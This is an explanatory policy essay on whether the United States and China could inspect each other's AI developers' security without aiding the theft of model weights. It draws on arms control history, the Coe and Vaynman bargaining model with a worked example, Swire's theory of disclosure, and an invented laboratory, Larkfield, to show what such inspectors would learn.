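# Counterintelligence Risks of Letting Foreign Inspectors Examine AI Developers' Security

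## What it means for one state to inspect another's AI developers

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI systems, and the two governments have started to discuss the dangers. A future agreement might require each state to protect its developers' systems from theft. Each side would then want to check that the other was complying, and one way to do so is to send inspectors. The inspectors would learn where the defences are weak, how the networks fit together and who runs them, which is roughly what a spy planning a theft would want to know. An inspection meant to confirm that a laboratory is secure may therefore help someone break into it. This is a problem for counterintelligence, which is the work of detecting and defeating another state's spying.

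No state has ever inspected the security of a rival's AI developers. We can only infer how such an inspection would go from arms control, where rival states have inspected each other for decades, and from commercial security work, where companies routinely pay outsiders to look for weaknesses.

### Model weights and the fear of losing them

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model's answers are good enough. Training can take months and many expensive chips, but the result is a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

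The file is also small for what it cost to produce. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive or travels over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. The thief still needs suitable chips to run the model, though far fewer than it took to train it. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The owner also cannot undo it. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can cut off a user who misuses it, but it cannot cut off someone running a stolen copy, and the thief can retrain the copy to remove any refusals the developer built in. None of this applies to developers who publish their weights for anyone to download. The worry is that an intruder will steal a model that a company keeps private, or the code and research ideas behind it, or will tamper with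 the model instead.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) thought it very likely that Chinese intelligence services were already targeting American developers, which he compared to private nuclear facilities. Much of his detail comes from an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, whose staff described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000 and Chinese-made components that might give their makers access. They also described a way to work out a small model's architecture from its hardware's power consumption alone. This would not by itself reveal the model's weights, because an architecture is only the plan for how those numbers connect. Arnold was also arguing for tighter regulation, and he was writing in mid-2025, so his account is weak evidence of how well the same companies defend themselves today.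 It is better evidence of how people in Washington's security circles see the threat, which will also affect a government's willingness to admit foreign inspectors.

The security a developer needs depends on who might attack it. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a scheme of five security levels for model weights, each defined by the attacker it should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop organised criminals and many disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop the few operations those states care about most. People who write about AI security now use the levels as shorthand, and some developers use them in planning. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, for example, recommended RAND levels to match the dangerous abilities a model might acquire. RAND does not rate companies, so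 a company that claims level 4 is making its own estimate. Inspection between the United States and China is awkward at the upper levels because the attackers that the defences must withstand include the inspecting state's intelligence services.

### What inspectors would examine

A security inspection examines who could steal or sabotage a model, while a safety evaluation tests what the model can do and whether it behaves well. People often conflate the two by calling both "audits", but a company might do well on one and badly on the other.

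Inspectors would probably begin by asking where every copy of the weights is. There are usually several, stored on the machines that serve customers, in backups, and on the systems where researchers experiment. Inspectors would then ask how each copy could be stolen or leaked.

Inspectors would get some of their answers from the buildings. They would look at doors, guards and cameras, at who can physically touch the servers, and, if they took Gladstone's warnings seriously, at whether someone outside could learn anything from the equipment's power use, electromagnetic emissions or noise. They would learn much more from the networks, such as whether the machines that hold the weights connect to the internet and how fast data can leave them. If a developer caps outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, the two-hour theft described above would take more than nine days, giving its staff a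 decent chance of noticing.

Inspectors would next check which employees and programs can read the weights, whether any one person can do so alone, and whether permission lapses when someone changes jobs. They would also have to consider the staff themselves, because a guard or an engineer with legitimate access can defeat expensive security equipment. Arnold wanted federal vetting and clearances for people who work on the riskiest models, with continuous training and programmes to spot insider threats. An inspector checking such a regime would need to see how the developer investigates its people, and perhaps read some of the files. Finally, inspectors would examine what the systems log, what sets off an alarm, who reads the alarms overnight, and how long they take to act.

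A developer could answer most of this with policy documents, which are usually reassuring but don't show whether staff follow them. To find that out, inspectors would have to look at actual settings and logs, talk to administrators, or carry out a penetration test, which is an authorised attempt to break in. Each specific weakness they record is called a finding. A more thorough inspection produces more findings, which makes the inspectors' notes more useful to someone trying to steal from the developer.

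### Why a rival's security is worth checking

A state has reason to want its competitor's AI developers to be secure, mainly because criminals or a third country's spies could steal a powerful model's weights from them and use the model against the state's own people. Governments already see each other's models as a potential threat. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November 2026 of "dangerous" Chinese models being used for cyberattacks. Bessent concluded that American companies must keep their lead, and he did not mention security. But a lead is less useful to either country if others can quickly copy its models.

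The other reason concerns promises of restraint. Suppose both states agree to keep models above some level of ability out of general use, and one complies by locking its strongest model away. If its security is poor and an outsider copies the model, the outsider can use it while the state that kept the agreement does not. A government could also leave security weak on purpose, let a friendly company "steal" the model, and deny everything. A rival that could inspect the security would have less reason to suspect this.

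Foreign inspection may be useful even though developers and their governments already have strong reasons to protect such valuable property. Arnold considered the domestic argument that companies already have strong incentives to behave responsibly, and rejected it because commercial firms cannot be expected to hold off a determined state. Rivalry between states adds another problem. Security slows research, so a developer in a race may decide to accept the risk of theft, even though part of the damage would fall on foreigners who had no say in that decision.

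This reasoning works for theft by third parties, but much less well when the most likely thief is the inspecting state, which loses nothing from the inspected state's poor security and may prefer it. The inspected state will keep that in mind when the inspecting state expresses concern about security.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states may never reach an agreement that nobody can check. Even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, they found that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology, and with serious effort could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years. But checking what a data centre trains or runs is a different task from checking how well its owner secures it.

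### When the defences are the secret

In most arms control, the secret is separate from what inspectors need to see. An inspector counting the warheads on a missile doesn't need to know their design, so the host can cover the warheads to hide it and still allow the count. Revealing the number also doesn't affect how well the missiles work.

Access that proves compliance can also help an attacker, a problem called the transparency–security trade-off. It exists in arms control too, but there the host can usually find something harmless to show. An inspector examining an AI developer's security needs to see the defences themselves, which are what the inspected state most needs to hide. The host can't conceal them without leaving nothing to inspect, and showing them makes them weaker. For example, an inspector checking the alarm that goes off when too much data leaves a network will want to know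 the threshold, and a thief who knows it can take the weights out slowly enough to stay under it. Inspections also have to be repeated, because networks, staff and software change from week to week and a clean report from the spring is little evidence of security by autumn. Each return visit lets the inspectors update what they know about the defences.

Arms control offers some parallels. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends experts to review the guards and barriers around nuclear material. As with inspections of AI developers' security, the experts examine the same measures that the host needs to keep secret. But the agency sends them only when the host government asks, and they go to advise rather than to satisfy a suspicious rival.

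A developer could probably show an inspector that it encrypts its weights, or that no single employee can release them, with little risk. Cryptographers have held since Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle in the nineteenth century that a good system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a developer whose security depends on nobody knowing how it works has bad security, and should fix it instead of hiding it. But an inspector might also learn of unfixed software flaws, the thresholds that trigger alarms, and administrators' names and home addresses, and Kerckhoffs's principle does not make any of those safe to reveal. The risk is therefore greatest for a badly defended developer, which has the most to lose from a visit and is also the one that an honest inspecting state would most want to visit.

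### Where matters stood in December 2026

The United States and China are now talking about AI, but not about inspecting each other. China's commerce ministry told reporters that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on the agreement. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government said "in November 2026" and called it AI. Both describe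 the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither mentions inspectors. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was not even clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

Expectations for the November dialogue were similarly modest. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account of China's state broadcaster, listed a shared way of grading AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, and a bigger role for other countries. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange comes closest to inspection, but telling a rival how one tests models is far less intrusive than letting its inspectors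 into AI developers.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described it as upcoming on 17 November, and so did Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) a week later. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That meeting was separate from the dialogue, and no public account of a November session of the dialogue seems to have appeared by early December. The session may have been delayed, or officials may have met without announcing it.

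Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the American companies SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. The audits may give the companies useful practice in admitting outsiders. But each company picks its own auditor, and an audit of model safety need not cover defences against theft. An auditor who answers to the company also poses a much smaller counterintelligence problem than an inspector who answers to a foreign government.

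The nearest thing to a joint plan is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group of Chinese and Western scholars. It describes how the two countries might use oversight, technical proofs and the computing infrastructure itself to check each other's commitments on AI. The scholars acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both governments could accept will take more research, more testing and the involvement of the authorities and companies concerned.

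## Deciding whether to admit rival inspectors at all

A rival's inspectors must see enough for the visit to reassure anyone, but if they see too much, the rival may do better by using what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this transparency–security trade-off is a large part of why states spend so much on weapons, about $2.7 trillion in 2016, when agreements to spend less could leave them better off. The paper's mathematical model makes it possible to work out when the trade-off leaves room for an agreement.

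### The model

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states, A and B, divide something worth 1, such as disputed territory, in every period. B can try to arm, and A wants to prevent it. Each period, A either offers B a share or takes costly action against it, such as war, sanctions, a covert attempt to overthrow B's government, or an arms build-up of its own. These actions all count as conflict, which ends the bargaining.

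If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. B can then secretly try to arm. An attempt costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$, and everyone learns of a success immediately. If the attempt fails, A may still detect it. When B is closed, A relies on its own spies, intercepts and satellites, and detects the attempt with probability $\tau_c$. When B is open, inspectors or other cooperation raise this probability to $\tau_o$. A never gets a false alarm. Both states value the next period at a fraction $\delta$ of the present one.

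Opening up also changes how a conflict would go, because inspectors may learn where B is weak. Coe and Vaynman therefore assume that B's openness never makes conflict worse for A or better for B. They prove that if openness had no effect on conflict, the two states could always reach a deal, however much B wanted to cheat, because B would lose nothing by opening itself until cheating became hopeless.

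In a closed deal, B promises not to arm and A relies on its own intelligence. In return A offers B a better share, which it withdraws if it catches B cheating. The deal is possible if

$$\delta[\lambda+\tau_c(1-\lambda)]S \ge -k+\delta\lambda[W_n^B-V_c^B]$$

$S$ is the surplus, or what the two states together save by having a deal. $W_n^B$ is what conflict would be worth to B once it had armed, and $V_c^B$ is what B gets with no deal. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, which is the surplus multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost of arming.

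In an open deal, B also accepts monitoring. Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 3 sets two conditions for it:

$$\delta[\lambda+\tau_o(1-\lambda)]S \ge -k+\delta\lambda[W_n^B-V_p^B]$$

$$1+\delta W_o^A-k+\delta[\lambda W_n^B+(1-\lambda)V_c^B]\le \frac{1}{1-\delta}$$

The upper one is called the transparency requirement. It is the same as the condition for a closed deal, but with the better detection rate and two changed terms. $V_p^B$ is now what B gets when A punishes it, which may be less than before because A can strike while B is still open. $S$ is now the surplus over what both states would get under that punishment.

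The lower one is the security requirement. $W_o^A$ is what A would get from conflict with an open B. B can instead throw the inspectors out and arm openly. The right side is the total value of all present and future periods, and it must be large enough to give each state at least what it could get by walking away. The more B reveals, the larger $W_o^A$ becomes, until no division of the total can satisfy both states.

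### A worked example

As an invented example, let $\delta$ be 0.9, so that all periods together are worth 10. B gives up 0.1 to attempt to arm, and the attempt succeeds with probability 0.2. Conflict is worth 9 to B once it has armed. Before that, conflict is worth 4.5 to each state, so it destroys 1 of the 10 units of value. A has a 0.2 chance of detecting a failed attempt unaided.

Without a deal, these two states end up in conflict, according to the test in the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. If A let B keep trying to arm, B could expect to get about 5.43, and A would not settle for less than 4.5. Those add up to 9.93, more than the roughly 9.64 that peace is worth after subtracting the resources B uses in its attempts. Each state therefore gets 4.5 from conflict, and a deal would save one unit.

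A closed deal fails because B's expected gain from cheating exceeds its expected loss. The gain is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (9 − 4.5), or 0.71, and the loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) × 1, or 0.324. A would have to detect about 74% of failed attempts on its own before B had reason to comply.

Now suppose B admits inspectors, and each unit of added detection shifts $c$ units of conflict value, the leak rate, from B to A. With $c$ at 0.3, raising detection from 0.2 to 0.85 shifts 0.195, so conflict is worth 4.695 to A and 4.305 to B. B's expected loss from cheating rises to 0.792, which exceeds the gain of 0.745, so B complies. The left side of the security requirement comes to 9.986, just under the limit of 10, so A keeps the deal too.

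If $c$ were 0.5, the same inspections would still deter B, but the left side would be 10.10 and the deal would fail. B could show less, but it would have to lower detection to 0.62 to meet the security requirement, and deterring B requires detection of 0.81.

| Leak rate | A's unaided detection | Least detection that deters B | Most detection the security requirement allows | Is a deal possible? |
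|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.74 | no limit | yes |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.90 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.92 | yes |

If A's unaided detection is 0.2, no deal is possible once the leak rate passes about 0.36. In the last row, A's own intelligence is better but still too poor for a closed deal. Because it leaves less for the inspectors to find out, a deal is possible even at the higher leak rate.

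### What happened when states negotiated

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so each navy could count its rivals' ships without inspectors, which made naval treaties possible. Soldiers and aircraft were harder to limit because civilians and factories could quickly switch to military work. France wanted inspections. Britain had little to hide except its weakness, but it refused, largely because inspectors would have discovered what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". An AI developer with poor security is in a similar position.

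Coe and Vaynman also compare two attempts to limit long-range nuclear weapons. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both superpowers' forces and send inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors in American factories. By the SALT I agreement of 1972 both sides had good satellites, and they agreed to rely on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence. They also limited missile silos and submarines, which satellites could count, instead of the missiles themselves, which satellites could not count reliably.

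Satellites could not keep track of the smaller, mobile missiles at issue in the INF talks, so any deal required openness from both sides. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time, and later realised it could not accept them itself. The second round produced a treaty in 1987, after American negotiators proposed narrower inspections and Soviet leaders decided that their generals exaggerated the danger. General Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, had warned that foreigners inspecting Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised the divisions were, but the politicians outvoted him.

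These cases and a fourth, Iraq, where Saddam Hussein feared that inspections would help the United States overthrow him, fit the model well. But the cases are few, and they have other possible explanations. The 1964 freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than its rival, which was reason enough to reject it. A government can also complain about spying because it sounds better than its real reason for opposing an agreement. Private documents are more convincing. In 1951 the CIA worked out which superpower would gain more "collateral" information from mutual inspection, meaning whatever inspectors learn beyond what they came to check. It recommended limits on inspection even though it saw inspection as the only way to be sure that the Soviet Union was complying. Officials clearly believed in the trade-off, but it is harder to show that it decided the outcome.

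### Three inspections or seven

The best-known dispute over how much inspection is enough was about nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States suggested 20, according to TIME's *world test ban chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

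Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, renewed the offer in December 1962. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said two to four inspections a year might be enough, but Dean remembered saying eight to ten. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Dean had held these conversations informally and without an interpreter. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, stood by Dean's figure but offered to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way to a site. He added that he did not fully understand why inspections gave Khrushchev such difficulty. In a July 1962 message reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, his ambassador in Moscow had suggested one reason, which was that Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles.

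By February 1963 the Americans had reduced their demand to seven inspections a year. Khrushchev would accept no more than three, and in July he withdrew even that offer. The treaty signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It provided for no inspections and covered only what each side could monitor for itself. The superpowers continued testing underground, and the National Security Archive, an American research group that publishes declassified documents, believes the treaty contributed to the arms race by making such tests routine.

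In the model's terms, the least openness that Washington would accept was greater than the most that Moscow would allow. Unlike the limits in the example, these kept changing. The American figure fell by almost two-thirds in under three years, and the Soviet one went from three to none, back to three, and then to none again. Each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. A government deciding about AI inspections will have to make the same kind of judgement and should not expect its engineers to calculate the answer.

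### From arming to neglecting security

In an agreement on AI security, B cheats by neglecting the security it promised. Neglect saves money and speeds up research, whereas arming costs money, so $k$ becomes negative and both conditions are harder to meet. But a state gains much less by neglecting security than by secretly acquiring nuclear weapons, and it suffers some of the damage itself if a thief gets in. B may therefore need less watching than a state tempted to build a bomb.

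Even so, A would struggle to monitor security alone. Satellite photos can show a data centre but not who has permission to copy the weights. A's hackers could find out by breaking in, but the agreement was meant to prevent such break-ins. A would also be reluctant to complain about what it found, because doing so would reveal the break-in.

The leak rate is probably high. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst where the thing to be inspected sits next to other secrets, and a security inspection largely examines the secrets themselves. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) gives another reason for pessimism. It compares 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply each is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Arms control failed for almost every technology that was both hard to distinguish and widely used,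 a combination the paper calls the "dead zone". Cyber weapons fall in this zone. An AI developer's defences, though not weapons, are also hard to judge from outside and tied up with everything else the company does. Developers can fix many weaknesses after a visit more easily than a navy can move a harbour, which might reduce the leak.

A more serious difference is that, in the model, A has to choose between keeping the deal and exploiting what it has learned, because exploitation means open conflict. A state that steals model weights may be able to do both. It could use its inspectors' notes to plan a theft, carry it out quietly, and send the inspectors back the following year. The upper limits in the table would then be too high, because they assume that A loses the benefits of the deal if it exploits B.

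Mutual inspection adds a further obstacle. Coe and Vaynman extended the model to let both states arm and monitor each other, and found that a deal opening both to inspection is impossible if the trade-off is too severe for either. This obstacle may be hard to overcome when one state can exploit what it learns better than the other can.

### Will better monitoring help?

Daley argues that technology could make an agreement harder to reach, despite the hope that it will let inspectors learn more while intruding less. He considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a certain size. Even bare reports of chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computers are. An analyst with good AI could learn much more by combining these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and data on power consumption,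 and could keep it all to analyze again when better AI came along.

Daley expects this to set off a vicious circle. The inspected state, fearing what its rival might infer, hands over less. The rival is then less sure that the inspected state is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks would reveal more, making the inspected state more fearful. Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to make information about compliance separable from other information. He expects it only to slow the circle.

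Daley gives no measurements to support this argument, and the worked example shows how it could be wrong. If AI extracts more from the same inspection, the leak rate rises, and an increase from 0.3 to 0.5 was enough to make the deal fail. But AI may also help A interpret its own satellite images and intercepts, and raising unaided detection to 0.5 made the deal work again. Daley is right only if the leak grows faster than this benefit. He probably is right about security inspections, because AI can help an attacker turn a network diagram into a plan of attack, but satellite photographs will not show whether administrators share passwords, however well AI reads them.

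Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, and think states can probably find workable trade-offs for most of the AI agreements they studied. They think the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much a check reveals beyond compliance, and what the rival's intelligence agencies already know. There might be no trade-off if a check revealed nothing beyond compliance, and there would be none if the rival's spies already knew everything inspectors might learn by accident. They also recommend keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors have less to discover by accident.

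Much of this optimism depends on hardware that could confirm what a data centre computes without revealing the details. It is harder to imagine a device that confirms that a company vets its engineers properly or that someone answers the alarms at night. The point about existing intelligence is also hard to apply, because the inspected state doesn't know what its rival's spies have found, and the rival won't tell it.

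### Before saying yes

A government should first consider what happens if it refuses inspection. In the worked example, the two states lost a tenth of everything they had to share if they made no deal, which gave them good reason to accept some risk. If refusal only means both countries carry on much as they are, a far smaller leak would make inspection worse than refusing.

The government should then decide what it needs to know about its rival's security, and whether its own intelligence can already tell it that. If so, it can make a closed deal without asking for inspectors and receiving a matching request in return. If not, it may still be able to choose a promise it can check with the intelligence it has, as the SALT negotiators did when they limited silos instead of missiles. A promise to keep the strongest models in a few named buildings is easier to check from outside than a promise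 to manage passwords well.

The government needs to estimate what new information the rival would gain by inspecting the country's own developers. The people who run the developers' defences are badly placed to do this, because they may be slow to admit that spies have already got in and, like the Soviet generals, may confuse danger to the country with embarrassment to themselves. Officials with no stake in the result should make the estimate and assess how long each weakness would take to repair. Developers can often patch a software flaw within days, but a badly sited building or an untrustworthy supplier could remain a problem for years.

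The hardest thing to establish is whether the government would notice its rival using a visit to prepare a theft. If it would not notice, it cannot deter the theft by threatening to end the agreement, so it should show inspectors only what would be safe for a thief to know.

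## Listing what a security review gives away

The worked example above reduced everything a rival might learn to one number, the leak rate. To estimate it for a real developer, a government would have to start by listing what inspectors would learn. That information would stay useful to a spy for anywhere from less than a week to more than ten years.

### What a review of one laboratory would record

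Larkfield is an invented laboratory with 1,000 employees, one office and two data centres. Inspectors spend three weeks there and write a thorough report. The table shows how the report could help a thief trying to copy the model weights from outside, and a recruiter trying to persuade or pressure someone at Larkfield into helping. The lifetimes in the table are rough judgements.

| What inspectors record | Use to a thief | Use to a recruiter of insiders | How long it stays useful |
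|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed weaknesses | Shows which defences will fail | Shows whose mistakes caused them, which a recruiter could use as pressure | Days to months for software, years for a badly sited building |
| Network map | Spares the thief a search, during which staff might notice the intrusion | Shows which jobs bring access to the weights | Months in detail, years in outline |
| Monitoring blind spots | Shows where a theft would go unnoticed | Helps convince a nervous employee that nobody will catch them | Until Larkfield changes its monitoring |
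| Physical layout | Shows where the servers are and what protects them | Picks out the guards, cleaners and technicians who can get near them | Years |
| Suppliers | Offers a route through a company with weaker defences | Adds people with access whom Larkfield never vetted | The length of the contract or the life of the equipment |
| Staff names and duties | Shows whom to deceive or impersonate | Supplies a shortlist | Years, sometimes a whole career |
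| Incident history | Shows what has worked before and how quickly staff reacted | Reveals grievances and disciplinary cases | Months for technical details, years for grievances and habits |

Information about people stays useful much longer than knowledge of unfixed software flaws, which is the more obvious worry but goes out of date fastest. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. American officials linked the hackers to China. The office could replace its computers, but the stolen records included details that people could not change, such as their relatives abroad, past debts and fingerprints.

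A security review reveals employees' duties, such as which of the thousand employees can read the weights, who approves exceptions, and who is on call at night. Names alone matter less, because AI researchers sign their papers and list their employers on networking sites. An intelligence recruiter who knew these duties could start with the right five people, while one who didn't might have to approach dozens, any of whom could report it.

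Spies can find insiders without an inspection. Arnold cites the indictment of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI technology from Google as an example of the authorities catching a spy only after the damage was done. According to American prosecutors, the engineer, Linwei Ding, copied confidential files for about a year, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. An employee can learn about such gaps in monitoring by working at the company, but a security review gives outsiders a written record of them from across the whole company.

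How much damage a report does by revealing a developer's suppliers may depend on which rival reads it. Gladstone AI, the consultancy whose warnings Arnold relayed, found that developers had no alternative to some Chinese parts, so a weakness in one could last as long as the developer needs the part. But a Chinese inspector might add little to what Chinese intelligence could learn from the manufacturer.

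The entries are also more useful to a thief in combination. A flaw in one machine may not matter much until a map shows that the machine connects to the one storing the weights, and it matters even more if nobody monitors that connection. Withholding the map would therefore make the list of flaws less dangerous, which is one reason to plan what inspectors will see during a visit. Even a clean result is of some use to a thief, because it shows where an attack would likely be a waste of time.

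### The argument that good security needs no secrecy

Some security specialists would object that Larkfield can show its defences to anyone if they are sound. Their argument rests on Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, which Claude Shannon later reduced to "the enemy knows the system". Kerckhoffs proposed it in 1883 for military ciphers used in the field, where the enemy might capture a codebook.

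Designers at the US National Security Agency apparently took this literally. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalled a former official telling him that the designers assumed the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

The rule makes sense because secrets get out, so it is best to depend on those that are easy to replace. An army can change a key in minutes, but replacing every cipher machine may take years. Larkfield can test each item in the table by asking how long it would take, and how much it would cost, to make the knowledge useless if a rival learned it tomorrow. Larkfield can quickly change a leaked password, but it would need far more time or money to make knowledge of a data centre's location or an engineer's gambling debts useless.

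Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't imply that publishing everything is safe. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, complained that an article on the subject implicitly took disclosure to mean revealing every detail, which supporters of disclosure don't recommend. Governments that design their ciphers to stay secure if captured often keep the designs secret anyway, as an extra layer of protection. The principle is also advice for someone designing a system, but Larkfield already has thousands of settings, some of them wrong, and telling its staff not to depend on secrecy won't protect them while they still do.

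### When disclosure helps the attacker

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. He was trying to reconcile the programmers' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships."

Publishing the code of widely used software usually does little for attackers, who can study the product anyway, but it helps defenders because outsiders find and report mistakes. Swire called this the open-source case. Revealing where a base has laid its traps is an example of the military case, in which disclosure helps attackers and does almost nothing for defenders. A warning about a new kind of attack may help both sides, a case he called information sharing, while repeating what is already in the public domain helps neither.

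Most of what Larkfield would show a rival's inspectors belongs to the military case. Swire found that disclosure helps defenders least when they know who is on their side and have a chain of command to put improvements in place. Larkfield knows who its engineers are, can tell them what to fix, and can hire its own testers. Open-source projects benefit from outsiders because many people look at the code and some report what they find, but a foreign inspector who spots a serious flaw may have orders to keep quiet about it. If the inspectors had to hand over every finding, the visit would be more like information sharing, but Larkfield couldn't tell whether they had left out the most valuable one.

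Swire attributed the disagreement between programmers and soldiers to how often attackers can try. His 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, describes a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but after that everyone knows where it is. In much of computer security, attackers can easily try again and again and tell each other what they learned. Someone attacking a popular program can buy many copies and ruin most of them looking for the one route the designer left open, so hidden traps don't work for long. Freedom to Tinker's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post about Swire's work, summarizes the rule by saying that secrecy makes more sense when probing a system is "impossible, expensive, or pointless".

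Anyone can probe Larkfield's public website all day, so hiding how the site works gains the company little. But a failed attempt to break into the network that holds the model weights might set off an alarm, lead to an investigation and close the route, so an attacker may get only one good try. By that reasoning, secrecy is most valuable for the defences around the weights, which are also what the inspectors would come to examine.

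Secrecy about monitoring lasts particularly well. A trespasser who falls into a pit finds out where it is, but can walk past a hidden camera without ever learning that it exists. Swire concluded that the usual arguments for openness apply much less to surveillance than to other defences. An inspector who reads Larkfield's alarm thresholds would therefore learn something that years of attempted break-ins might not reveal. Swire also suggested filling in the old pits and digging new ones at unpredictable times, so that the attacker's map becomes useless. Larkfield could change its alarm thresholds in this way after a visit, but not its walls.

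Openness could also benefit security here. Strong defences deter attackers who can see them, and staff who expect inspectors will probably fix problems they would otherwise have left. Swire also thought that organisations without competitors, especially government agencies, tend to hide more than is good for security. His 2006 follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, distinguishes secrecy that protects a system from secrecy that protects a market position. AI developers have many commercial reasons for secrecy, so a government shouldn't assume a document is dangerous to show just because a developer objects.

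Swire's model can't be used to calculate any of this. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) pointed out that the model ranks the effects as high or low and attaches no numbers. The model also gives little guidance on cases where the audience is one of the attackers. Swire was mostly comparing secrecy with publication, which lets friendly experts see the same information as attackers. Showing a document only to a rival's inspectors may help the rival without reaching anyone else who could improve the defence.

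### What nuclear plants and power companies keep confidential

The people who protect nuclear plants and power grids act as though disclosure could do harm. In the United States, the detailed security plans of nuclear plants are Safeguards Information, a legal category that also covers the location of some vital equipment. Only people who need it for their work and have passed a background check may see it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inspects the plants, tells the public whether its security inspectors found problems but leaves out the details. The International Atomic Energy Agency advises governments to keep information confidential if its release could weaken the protection of nuclear material.

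Rules from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation require power companies in the United States and Canada to protect information, such as network layouts and collections of network addresses, that could help someone gain access to important control systems. The rules exclude policy statements, device names and single addresses without context, on the grounds that these pose no threat by themselves. This resembles the distinction between Larkfield's general promises and the map that shows how it carries them out.

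In 2018 an American utility agreed to pay a $2.7 million penalty after a contractor copied data from the utility's network to the contractor's own systems. Records of more than 30,000 pieces of equipment, some with network addresses, were then exposed on the internet for 70 days. The contractor had no evident intent to cause harm. Honest inspectors could make the same mistake with Larkfield's files, and a criminal gang could then obtain information that the inspecting state never meant to use. Even between states that trust each other, it therefore matters who holds the inspectors' notes and how securely.

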